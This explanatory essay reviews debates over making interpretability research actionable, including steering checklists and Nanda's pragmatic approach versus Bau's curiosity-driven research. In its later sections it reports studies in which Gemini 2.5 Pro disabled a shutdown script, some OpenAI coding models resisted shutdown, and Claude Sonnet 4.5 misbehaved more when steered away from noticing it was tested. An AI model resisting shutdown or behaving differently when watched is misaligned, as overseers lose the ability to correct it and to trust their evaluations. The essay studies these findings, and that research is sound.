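Agents also make it easy to find meaningless results. If each irrelevant intervention has a 5% chance of correcting a given error by accident, and the results are independent, an agent that tries 100 of them has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that appears to work. Testing that intervention on new examples would expose most of these accidents, but the user has to know to ask for the test, and the philosophy students in the PatchLens workshop found it hard to plan experiments.

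### Why research seldom leads to action

Orgad and colleagues mainly blame three groups of problems that reinforce one another, rather than a lack of new methods. The first is incentives. Journals and conferences accept a new method without an application, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Interpretability also lacks agreed benchmarks on which researchers must show an improvement, as they must elsewhere in machine learning.

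Many studies use small models and simple tasks, such as predicting one token, although real replies contain hundreds. Researchers often compare a new method only with other interpretability methods, not with prompting or fine-tuning. To use these methods, people need to understand a model's internals and learn specialised libraries, and the companies with the strongest models keep the weights secret. Because few people deploy the methods, researchers get little feedback on how to improve them.

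The diagnosis fits much of the evidence on steering, especially on missing baselines and closed models. Its claim about incentives is plausible but harder to confirm. Incentives may explain why researchers produce few useful tools, but engineers decide whether to use a tool based on the tool itself. Better incentives also wouldn't give engineers access to the internals of closed models.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by actions, which they define as decisions people would not have made without it. They rate work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions with code. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action has a useful effect outside interpretability. A detailed recipe that nobody has tried is high on concreteness and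 low on validation.

Their companion guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), places most existing work low on both. It gives weight-editing methods such as ROME as examples of work that scores high on both. But ROME did far worse under realistic conditions than in its original experiments, which shows how much a rating for validation depends on the test.

### A steering paper against the checklist

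Orgad and colleagues end with a six-step checklist for researchers. The paper on conditional steering by Lee and colleagues is a good one to try it on, because it aims at a practical use:

| Step | How the paper does |
|---|---|
| 1. Define a clear goal | Well. The model should refuse only chosen kinds of request. |
| 2. Identify the audience | Fairly well. It mentions content moderation and specialised assistants, so the readers who could act are mainly engineers. |
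| 3. Propose concrete actions | Well. It gives a formula, a four-step procedure and open-source code. |
| 4. Validate empirically | Well. The team built the system and measured how often it refused. |
| 5. Use realistic settings | Partly. The models have up to 32 billion parameters, but a language model wrote the harmful prompts behind the main condition vector. |
| 6. Use actionable metrics | Partly. It measures unwanted refusals, but its headline comparison is with plain steering. |

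The proposal is clearly concrete and moderately well validated. The fifth step matters because the team built the vector by contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general collection. The two sets differ in subject and style as well as in harmfulness, and any of these differences could trigger the switch. Harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, as in PatchBench, test for this directly.

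For the sixth step, plain refusal steering is a weak baseline because it refuses nearly everything. An engineer would want comparisons with the same rule written into a prompt, a small LoRA adapter, and a text classifier that triggers a fixed refusal. The prompting and fine-tuning baselines are probably the checklist's most valuable requirement. But a paper could pass all six steps and still be useless to an engineer who rents a closed model, unless the researchers considered what that engineer can access when they chose their audience.

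### Definitions before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that the field has enough methods, but they think researchers should start with definitions. Only 11% of the conference papers they counted formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Their five-point checklist covers a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of whether the explanation matches the model, a real use, and evaluation with the intended users.

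Some researchers want more studies with people, but these are slow and expensive. They therefore propose using automatic scores only after checking that the scores predict how well people do a particular job. For a steering tool, the check might be whether a higher AxBench score leads to fewer customer complaints. Without such a check, a developer who chooses the method with the higher score may gain nothing.

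One objection is that deep learning itself succeeded through trial and error, long before anyone had a good theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, whereas explanations have no such signal. The reply is convincing for attribution scores but weaker for interventions. Anyone can measure whether a steered model is more polite, and steering methods did improve quickly once AxBench gave researchers a common test. For interventions, a definition is most needed for the side effects, since "without harming the model" means little until someone says which abilities count. (Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism at methods that promise to help users, and exempt research that seeks only to understand models.)

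### Starting with the simplest method

Nanda, Smith and colleagues propose that researchers choose a task before a method. Researchers would first pick a long-term goal, such as being able to test future models reliably, and then a "proxy task" that can be measured on a current model. They would try the simplest methods first, including prompting, and develop a new one only if these fail.

The main example Nanda's team gives is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering the model away from recognising that it was being tested raised the measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better despite years of work on them. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations, and concluded that it would have learned more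 by testing them on tasks.

The same approach can show that no intervention is needed. In another of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it was told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

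If more researchers worked this way, interpretability would probably become more useful, but people might steer models less often. Prompting would solve many of the problems, and researchers would need interventions only for cases like the Sonnet audit, where prompting isn't enough.

None of the three proposals for research practice has been tested as a tool would be. Nanda's team offers case studies from its own and related work, which can't show what other approaches would have achieved with the same effort. The two checklists are recent, and nobody appears to have measured whether papers that follow them gain more users. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that earlier calls for better evaluation did not lead to cumulative progress, which is a reason to doubt that another checklist will do much unless reviewers enforce it.

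### The case for curiosity

David Bau, one of the researchers behind ROME, answered Nanda at a workshop in December 2025 by arguing that questions such as what it means to think or to believe are worth pursuing even without a practical reason. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts that the glassmakers of Venice were successfully making spectacles in 1600, and that Galileo then used their glass to build a telescope. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could reveal distant ships, but he also pointed it at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI offers a similar opportunity, because it gives people a second example of intelligence, and one that they can take apart.

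The argument is strongest as a claim that the uses of a discovery are hard to predict. Research can earn credit on a checklist only for uses that someone can already name, and the most important uses may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. A commenter on the post by Nanda's team made the same point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world.

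Steering and editing offer some evidence that research begun out of curiosity can lead to practical methods. Orgad and colleagues trace weight editing partly to a 2021 paper that described feed-forward steps as a kind of lookup table and recommended no particular action. The Sonnet audit, the pragmatists' favourite example, also began with curiosity. Nanda, Smith and colleagues report that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic first wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told Nanda's group that objective tasks help to check a result at the end but are not especially helpful during the research.

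One of Bau's readers objected that Galileo was not idly curious. He was already deeply involved in the dispute over whether the Earth moved, and hoped the telescope would help settle it. Bau agreed, changed the text and added that some questions are more important than others. Galileo's story also leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing, so it can't show how often the strategy works.

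Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and that some of the field should do it. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of it, because they enjoy it. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then testing the idea with a prediction about the model's behaviour. Two weeks may be too short for the kind of discovery Bau has in mind, though the team allows extensions and longer periods for slower work. Orgad and colleagues also leave room for exploratory research, so the disagreement is over how much of the field's effort it should get.

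Bau considers helping people understand what AI systems know a more important aim than scientific curiosity. His example is a study in which researchers taught human players new chess concepts found inside AlphaZero, a chess program. Orgad and colleagues cite the same study as a good example of actionable research. Chess players can learn from such studies without handling a model's activations, so interpretability could become widely useful in this way even if hardly anyone outside the field learns to steer a model.
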